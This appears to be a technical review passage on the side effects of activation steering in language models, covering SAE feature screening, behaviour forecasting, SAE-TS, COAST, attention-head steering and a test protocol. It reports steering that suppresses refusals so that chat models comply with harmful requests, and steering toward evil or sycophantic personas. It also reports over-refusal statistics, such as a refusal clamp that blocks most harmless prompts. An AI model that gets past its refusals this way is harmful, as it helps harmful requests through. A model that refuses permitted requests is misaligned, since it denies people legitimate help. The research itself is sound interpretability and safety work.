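*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses a first-order formula to describe how an edit spreads. The gradient ∇φ_j(h) is the direction in the residual stream that raises feature j fastest, so an edit along d_i disturbs every feature whose gradient has a sizeable component along d_i. When a feature is clamped and the reconstruction error is kept, the edit's strength α is the clamp value minus the feature's current activation, c_i − f_i(h), so the disturbance varies from token to token.

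If feature j belongs to an SAE at the edited layer and is active, its gradient is its row of encoder weights, as in the two-feature example from the section on clamping. At a later layer, the gradient also depends on what the attention heads and MLPs compute in between. Two features can therefore have perpendicular decoder directions at the edited layer and still affect each other at later layers. Because those computations depend on the text, the same edit can change feature j in one sentence but not in another.

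Small overlaps matter because there are so many features. Suppose that all the gradients have length 1 and point in random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Their dot products with d_i would typically be about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in size. With α = 80, an average feature would shift by less than 2. But about 1.6% of random directions overlap with d_i by more than 0.05 in either direction, so in a dictionary of 16,384 features, around 270 would shift by more than 4. Real features do not point in random directions, and those with related meanings often overlap far more.

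The formula becomes less accurate as the edit gets stronger, because it leaves out a term that grows with α² and does not account for thresholds. A feature well below its threshold has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change, but a strong enough edit can still activate it. The formula may therefore underestimate the spread at the strengths where the damage is greatest.

Duan calls the approximation "motivational only" and uses it to choose statistics that might predict side effects. The experiments add one feature's direction at a single token, with α = 1, and count how many features change at a later layer. They confirm that the edit disturbs other features. Crowding among decoder directions was the best predictor of these side effects in GPT-2 small but not in every model, and a correlation would not establish that crowding causes them.

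Better evidence comes from experiments that change how much steering affects other features. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) built vectors that raise one chosen SAE feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. Across a range of tasks, these vectors balanced steering and coherence better than either plain decoder directions or contrastive activation addition. This would be expected if disturbing other features causes some of the incoherence. It doesn't show that the disturbance also causes the losses on MMLU or the changes in political attitudes.

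### Overlap that reflects real associations

Some off-target effects probably come from correlations the model has learned, and not from superposition, the packing of many concepts into too few dimensions. Opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together in training text, so a model may well use one to predict the other. Steering with a feature that represented only anti-abortion views would then still change the model's answers about immigration.

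Prompts can reveal an association between views on abortion and immigration without any edit to the activations. In an appendix, Durmus and colleagues report giving Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that described a position on abortion, then asking it about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt generally supported abortion rights and 51.5% of the time when it generally opposed abortion. This 35-point difference is larger than the 21.6-point effect of steering with the anti-abortion feature. However, a prompt that *strongly* supported abortion rights gave 40.9%, so the rate did not fall steadily as support increased.

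The feature's cross-topic effect could therefore come from an association the model learned, which any mention of abortion views would trigger. A better SAE would not remove such a side effect. The link between gender bias and age bias might have the same explanation, but the prompting experiment covers only abortion and immigration.

### Features that mix or split concepts

If one SAE feature represents two things that usually occur together, turning it up strengthens both. The gender bias feature may be such a mixture, because it activates on discussions of gender bias, which contain both criticism of stereotypes and the stereotypes themselves. This could explain why turning it up raised the bias score. Another possible reason, offered by Anthropic, is that the steered model emphasizes gender so much that the test scores its answers as biased.

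A concept can be split across several features, each covering only part of it. O'Brien and colleagues found at least two features that increased refusals, and concluded that one feature alone doesn't control the model's natural refusals. Templeton and colleagues suspected that steering with only one of several related features may require an extreme value. The extra strength causes damage of its own.

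Support for both explanations is indirect. O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic both suggest that larger SAEs, whose features tend to be more specific, could allow more precise steering, but neither tested this. A direct test would be to steer one model towards the same concept with features from SAEs of several sizes, adjust the steering strengths until the concept appears equally often, and compare how much performance drops on unrelated tests.

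The double-clamp experiment in Phi-3 Mini doesn't show whether two moderate clamps would match the effect of a single strong one. Clamping two features at 4 did little damage and clamping two at 12 did a lot, but the evaluation used the weaker setting against automated attacks and the stronger one on Wild Guard.

### Activations the model never met in training

During training, a model's later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A steering edit can move activations well outside that range. Anthropic speculates that additive steering may create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model.

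Some of these states are unusual because of their size. A long enough vector shrinks everything else in the stream when the next layer rescales it, as described in the section on adding a vector. This would make it harder for the model to use the information in the question, whatever concept the vector represents. Other states are unusual because of which features are active together. A refusal feature normally rises together with features for danger or illegality. If a hook holds it at 12 during an arithmetic problem, the later layers receive a signal to refuse without the danger or illegality features that usually accompany it.

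Editing activations on the prompt's tokens can cause further errors. Anthropic steered every token, including those of the user's question, and warns that this may change how the model processes the question. A wrong answer could then result from errors in processing the question as well as from errors in generating the answer.

Several results fit this explanation. All 29 of Anthropic's features began to reduce accuracy at about the same steering strength, which would be unlikely if each feature's particular overlaps were the main cause. The philosophy feature did as much damage to Phi-3 Mini as the refusal feature did. In the CorrSteer experiments from the previous section, steering with random features pushed MMLU accuracy far below chance.

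This is closer to a test than the evidence on mixed and split features, because random features have no intended meaning that could explain the damage. But random features also overlap with other features, and a longer vector moves those features further, so the disturbance from overlap grows with length. To separate the two explanations, researchers could apply many edits of the same length, calculate how far each one disturbs the features used in a particular task, and check whether the most disturbing edits reduce accuracy the most. If all the edits reduced accuracy by about the same amount, length would be the better explanation.

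### Errors that build up during generation

An odd word early in a steered answer becomes part of the context for every later word, so errors can build up as the model writes.

O'Brien and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B look like an example of errors compounding over several steps. When they raised the clamp on one refusal feature from 2.5 to 3, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 53.1% on MMLU and from 60.7% to 7.1% on GSM8K. An MMLU answer is a single letter, while a GSM8K answer is a chain of written steps in which one mistake can spoil the result. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, a chain of eight steps is correct 85% of the time. At 90% per step, the chain is correct only 43% of the time.

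That calculation assumes independent errors, so it shows that long answers can suffer badly even if the model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later ones. Errors compound in the stricter sense when one error makes further errors more likely. Either independent or compounding errors could produce the difference between the two tests. MMLU scores also have a floor, since even a badly damaged model gets about a quarter of the questions right if it picks a letter.

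The best evidence that the text already written matters comes from McKenzie and colleagues' recovery experiments, in which steered text was much more relevant when it followed an on-topic passage. Earlier text can therefore considerably weaken an edit's effect, and off-topic text presumably strengthens it. This is consistent with Zhu and Zhu's finding that short edits reduce accuracy less than steering throughout an answer, although that could also be because shorter edits disturb fewer activations.

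Side effects don't depend on this build-up. Duan edits a single token and measures the change in other features before the model has written anything. Siu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with one token, and steering still changed the models' moral judgements. They also found that steering barely affected reasoning, but this result is limited because they tested reasoning mainly with questions of this type, which gave the model no chance to go wrong over several steps.

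One could measure the build-up of errors directly by stopping steered and unsteered solutions to the same arithmetic problems halfway, then having both the steered and the unsteered model finish each one. If the unsteered model does much worse after a steered first half than after its own, the steered text itself is lowering accuracy. If it does about as well, the loss in accuracy comes mainly from the edit acting on the activations at each step.

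## Predicting and limiting off-target effects

Fully testing every candidate edit is slow, so researchers have tried to predict which edits will disturb other behaviour and to design edits that disturb it less.

### Screening SAE features before steering

Duan asked whether statistics computed without steering can predict which SAE features will have few side effects. The study covers 300 features in each of four settings: GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M with ReLU SAEs, Gemma 2 2B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. Each edit adds a feature's decoder direction at strength 1 at the last token of a 48-token passage. Some passages activate the feature strongly, some are random, and some don't activate it.

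The first measure is stability. If Δℓ_i is the change in the logits on passage i and m is the average change over all passages, then

S = average of |cos(Δℓ_i, m)|

This equals 1 if the edit always moves the logits along the same line. The second measure is spread, the number of features in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. Without the division, features would score badly just for having a large effect.

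The predictors fall into four groups:

- geometry, including how crowded the decoder direction is (its average overlap with its nearest neighbours)
- how often and how strongly the feature is active
- which other features are active at the same time
- the direct logit footprint, the size of the logit change that the direction would cause on its own

Duan combined all of these except activation strength in a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, and tested it on features left out of the fitting. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The stability column uses S without the absolute value.

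| Setting | Stability | Number of features disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These predictions beat those based on activation frequency alone in every setting. But the best single predictor differed between models, so no simple rule such as "avoid crowded features" holds for all of them. The number of disturbed features correlated most strongly with crowding in GPT-2 (0.47) and with the logit footprint in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). In Gemma, the strongest single correlation was between encoder vector length and stability (0.35).

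For a practical test, Duan ranked new features by predicted cleanliness and steered with 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking on new passages. An asterisk marks a difference between the groups that was statistically significant:

| Setting | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Spread, clean | Spread, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610* | 0.538 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879* | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
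| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433* | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209* | 0.281 |

Screening worked on both measures only in GPT-2, where the result for spread was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. It failed on spread in Pythia and on stability in the two larger models. The failure in Gemma was predictable because the regression's correlation with S was only 0.03. Llama's 26% reduction in spread is the most useful result, but with an SAE four times as wide, the benefit was less consistent and appeared in stability instead of spread.

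Stability was also low in absolute terms in the larger models. Even the "clean" features had a stability of about 0.2, meaning they changed the logits in a largely different direction on each passage.

The edits were also much weaker than those people use to steer text. A strength of 1 is about 0.1% of the average activation norm that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in Gemma 2 2B, which may partly explain the weak results for that model. In GPT-2, doubling the strength to 2 reduced the advantage in spread. Screening also requires first measuring the side effects of a few hundred features in the same model and SAE to fit the regression.

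### Forecasting changes in behaviour

Developers usually care more about changes in behaviours such as refusal or honesty than about which features steering disturbs. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how steering would change 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered with difference-of-means vectors, so their results are only indirect evidence about SAE features.

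To test the forecasts, they steered each behaviour at five strengths that left the text intact. A judge model scored about 128,000 answers per model on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. On average, each of these vectors also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

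About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers. Many apparently separate side effects may therefore be parts of one change in style, although answer length explained at most 19% of them.

The similarity between two steering vectors' directions, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, explained at most 23% of the variation in these tests. This is partly because similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Steering with a vector that had low similarity to the refusal direction could also still affect refusal.

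The method that Ong and colleagues propose needs only text from the unsteered model:

1. Collect 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers, and record the activations at the layer to be edited and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. Have the judge score the answers. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe r_j that predicts the score from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
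4. For a steering vector v_i, compute the predicted effect on behaviour j as (Wv_i)·r_j.

W estimates how the layers in between change the vector, and the probe estimates how the changed vector would affect the behaviour. A positive result predicts more of the behaviour and a negative one predicts less.

Among the 10% of side effects with the largest predicted values, the predicted sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. For new steering vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 when the similarity of the vectors was used as the predictor. Repeating the measurements with other prompts gave a correlation of 0.83 to 0.91 with the original measurements, so the paper's claim that side effects are "largely predictable" is too strong. These figures also cover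 only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reasonably well.

The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour it affects. Ranking behaviours by their average change under other steering vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast from unsteered text did, but this ranking requires steering experiments. A developer who steers one model repeatedly could measure once which behaviours steering changes most, and then use the forecast to predict the direction of change for each new vector.

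Better probes would probably help more than a better W. Even when Ong and colleagues ran the edit and applied the probes to the actual change in activations, the correlations stayed between 0.33 and 0.45. The judge is another weak point. A second judge model agreed with it closely, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours.

### Building a vector from measured effects

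Researchers can also use measured effects to design the vector itself. Chalnev and colleagues built the vectors mentioned in the previous section this way, using a method called SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS). It avoids relying on a feature's decoder direction, which can promote something other than what activates the feature. For example, feature 12904 in Gemma 2 2B activates on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years.

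The method finds a vector whose measured effect is the wanted feature:

1. Take a steering vector x and scale it so that it raises the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. Generate text with it.
2. Run the finished text through the model and encode the activations with an SAE. For each feature, subtract its average value in unsteered text from its average value here. The differences form the effect vector y.
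3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and scale each x to length 1. Fit a linear map ŷ = xM + b, where b is an offset.
4. For a target feature j, let M_j be the j-th column of M. Compute the vector below and scale it to length 1.

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

M_j is the direction that the map predicts will raise feature j most per unit of length. The formula doesn't explicitly keep the other features still, but solving for a vector that changes only feature j, using the pseudoinverse of M, worked much worse. Chalnev and colleagues explain that the scaling in step 1 already partly limits changes to other features. A vector that disturbs many features reaches the limit on cross-entropy at a small scale, so its measured effect on the target is small too. The fitted map therefore favours vectors that raise the target with little other disturbance.

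They tested the method by having the base model continue the words "I think" for 32 tokens on nine topics. GPT-4o mini rated topic and coherence, each rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, and the score is the product of the two. The averages at the best strength were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-TS | 0.360 | 0.338 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
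| Pseudoinverse | 0.120 | – |

The largest gain was for London in the smaller model, from 0.006 with the decoder direction to 0.538. In the larger model, contrastive activation addition did better on four of the nine topics.

Some of the gain may come from how the judge rates text. Steering with only the second term of the formula raised coherence from 0.64 to 0.72, a gain that random vectors did not produce. It also put a proper noun in almost every text, and the judge may have preferred such texts. The evaluation did not cover knowledge, refusals or attitudes, so it shows that short texts became less incoherent but not that side effects decreased in general.

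### Rotating the activation instead of adding to it

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces COAST, an edit that keeps the length fixed. It searches for the activation that disturbs everything else least while having that length and a chosen cosine similarity to the steering direction.

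Scale the activation h and the steering direction d to length 1, and call the wanted cosine α. The candidates are all vectors x of length 1 with d·x = α. In three dimensions they form a circle around d, like a line of latitude around a pole. The cost of moving from h to x is

J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text, also scaled to length 1. This matrix of second moments makes a change expensive along directions in which normal activations tend to be large. COAST then takes these steps:

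1. Rotate h straight towards d until the cosine is α.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost, 2Σ(x − h), and remove the parts that would change the length or the cosine.
3. Move x a short distance against what remains, staying on the circle.
4. Multiply the result by the activation's original length.

Step 1 alone is an older method called Slerp. It is already the best solution if disturbances cost the same in every direction.

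For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6, and suppose the second moment is 1 along the second axis and 0.1 along the third. Slerp shrinks the second and third components by the same factor and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Minimizing the squared change weighted by second moment gives about (0.6, 0.58, 0.56), which nearly preserves the second component and mostly shrinks the third, where the weight is smaller. Excluding the term along d, which is the same for both, the weighted squared change falls from 0.017 to 0.007.

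Nguyen and colleagues used a steering method called COAST to try to make four chat models comply with harmful requests while keeping their accuracy on six ability tests of 100 questions each. When COAST and ordinary vector addition made the models comply equally often, the models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate. COAST slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

COAST, however, performed about the same as Slerp. Averaged over all strengths, their accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points in any model and their attack success by at most 2.1 points, and each method was ahead in some cases. Most of COAST's advantage over addition therefore comes from something it shares with Slerp, such as keeping the length fixed, rather than from the second moments.

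One reason may be that the experiments used a single gradient step, whereas the proof that COAST finds the best solution assumes a continuous path towards it. The method also divides Σ by its largest eigenvalue, so if one direction dominates the activations, as Delisle and Tan found in several models, a single step would protect little besides that direction.

The paper also reports correlations stronger than −0.9 between J and accuracy in Qwen 2.5 14B, and concludes that J reliably predicts lost performance. But each correlation combines weak and strong edits. Stronger edits generally increase J and lower accuracy, so many other measures that grow with edit strength would also correlate with accuracy.

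### Editing selected attention heads

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from steering the residual stream, which combines the outputs of all earlier layers. They studied six personas, including humorous, sycophantic and evil, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

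Strengthening a persona made coherence collapse early. In one example, a system prompt told Qwen to be humorous, and its advice on recycling scored 88 for humour and 78 for coherence. Adding the humour vector with a coefficient of 1 raised humour to 91 but lowered coherence to 46.

Standard tests largely failed to detect the loss of coherence. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original value for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity did not track coherence reliably, and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, declined only modestly and at higher strengths.

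To steer with fewer side effects, Izawa and colleagues locate the heads that produce the persona:

1. Collect answers under system prompts that ask for the trait and under neutral ones. Compute the difference of means at the input and output of every attention part and MLP.
2. Find the layer where the persona's direction in the residual stream turns sharply and then stays stable. This happened after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama.
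3. Score each head in that layer by the dot product between its own contribution and the whole attention part's difference vector. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas.
4. During the answer, add each selected head's difference vector, multiplied by a coefficient, to that head's output.

Setting high-scoring heads to zero sharply reduced the trait in answers written under a persona prompt, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Removing random heads did not reduce the trait.

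The researchers compared places to steer by the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the selected attention heads reached 60.7, compared with 29.6 for the residual stream after attention and 17.8 after the MLP. The selected heads did best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. In Llama, the three exceptions were attempts to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. For hallucination, the stream after attention reached 56.3 and the heads 38.5.

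The explanation that the residual stream is the wrong place to edit needs some qualification. In both models, a head's output o_i reaches the stream through a linear map W_i. Adding αv_i to the output of each selected head therefore changes the stream by

α Σ v_i W_i

This sum is an ordinary vector added just after attention, so a program could store it and add it with the simple hook described earlier. The benefit must come from a better direction at that point, one that leaves out what the other heads and earlier layers contribute.

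In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, such heads were spread over several layers, so finding them may take more work.

### Steering only when a test passes

All these edits act on every request, including those that don't need them. Conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, first tests the activations and edits them only if the test passes. A simple test compares a dot product with a threshold:

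x' = x + αv if w·h > θ, and x' = x otherwise

Here h is the activation at the last prompt token, and w is a direction that separates, say, harmful from harmless requests. For one text at a time, two hooks are enough:

```python
state = {"on": False}

def check(x, hook):                  # attached at layer 8
    if x.shape[1] > 1:               # prompt pass
        state["on"] = bool(x[0, -1] @ w > theta)

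def steer(x, hook):                  # attached at layer 12
    return x + alpha * v if state["on"] else x
```

The test runs at an earlier layer than the edit, so its result is ready before the prompt reaches layer 12. If the test ran at a later layer, the program would have to process the prompt twice to steer it. The program runs the test once and uses the result for the whole answer. Repeating the test at every token would let the edit stop when it is no longer needed, but the test would then also respond to the steered text.

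O'Brien and colleagues' measurements on Phi-3 Mini give an idea of what a test could save. With the refusal feature clamped to 12, the model refused 96.0% of harmful and 68.4% of harmless Wild Guard prompts, compared with 58.3% and 6.0% without steering. If the test passes a share q of prompts, and its errors are unrelated to how the model would answer, the refusal rate becomes

q × (rate with steering) + (1 − q) × (rate without steering)

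The value of q for each kind of prompt depends on the quality of the test. In AxBench, the SAE features that best detected a concept ranked a text with the concept above one without it 91.7% of the time. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 5% of the wrong texts lets through 62% of the right ones. With a test this good, the model would refuse about 82% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones. This would remove most of the unwanted refusals but lose more than a third of the gain on harmful prompts.

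Many tests would do worse. Ong and colleagues accepted a probe if it ranked such pairs correctly at least 76% of the time in five of six types of prompt, and between 21 and 30 of the 67 behaviours fell short of this standard. If a test ranked 76% of pairs correctly, the same threshold would let through only 26% of the right texts, and the model would refuse about 68% of harmful prompts. The real losses could be larger, because a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model may also get it past the test.

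A test can also scale an edit gradually. In the experiments with COAST and Slerp, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the target cosine by the absolute value of the activation's current cosine with d, so activations unrelated to the concept hardly change. They did not do this for ordinary addition, so some of COAST's advantage over addition may come from this rule. Under this rule, the edit can weaken or reverse the existing component along d but never make it larger, so the results provide little evidence about strengthening a concept that is absent.

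### A test protocol for one edit

The following comparisons separate the effect of one edit from other possible causes of the same result. They should all use the same prompts, sampling settings and answer length. The prompts for the final test must differ from those used to choose the feature, layer and strength.

1. Unedited model. Run the same code with the hook attached and the edit switched off. This rules out mistaking the model's normal behaviour, or a fault in the test program, for an effect of steering.

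2. SAE reconstruction alone. Encode and decode the activations without changing a feature. If the hook drops the reconstruction error, this run rules out blaming the clamp for damage caused by the SAE. If the hook keeps the error, the run only checks the code.

3. Random direction of equal norm. Replace the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. For a clamp, the length has to match at every token, so the hook adds (c − f(x))u, where f(x) is the feature's current value and u is a random vector as long as the decoder direction. This rules out mistaking the effect of any push of that size for the effect of the concept. One random vector may be unusually mild or harmful, so it is better to try at least ten. Random SAE features that are active about as often and as strongly make a stricter control, because their directions are ones the model actually uses.

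4. Prompting. Ask the unedited model for the behaviour in a system prompt, and compare the two methods where they produce it equally strongly. This rules out crediting activation editing with something an instruction can do as well. It can also reveal side effects that come from associations the model has learned, as with Claude 3 Sonnet's answers on abortion and immigration.

5. Sweep of strengths. Test at least five strengths in each direction, from no visible effect to incoherent text, and record the target behaviour and the side effects at each. This rules out mistaking a badly chosen strength for a bad direction. It also prevents a method from looking safer merely because its edit was weaker. The answers should be as long as those in the intended use.

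6. Unrelated tasks. Measure knowledge, written arithmetic, instruction following, coherence in long answers, and refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. This rules out mistaking success on the target for an edit without side effects. Multiple-choice questions are not enough, since Izawa and colleagues found almost unchanged MMLU scores in models whose text had collapsed. The tests also need enough questions. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. Counting how many individual answers changed from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right, can reveal smaller losses than comparing the two averages.
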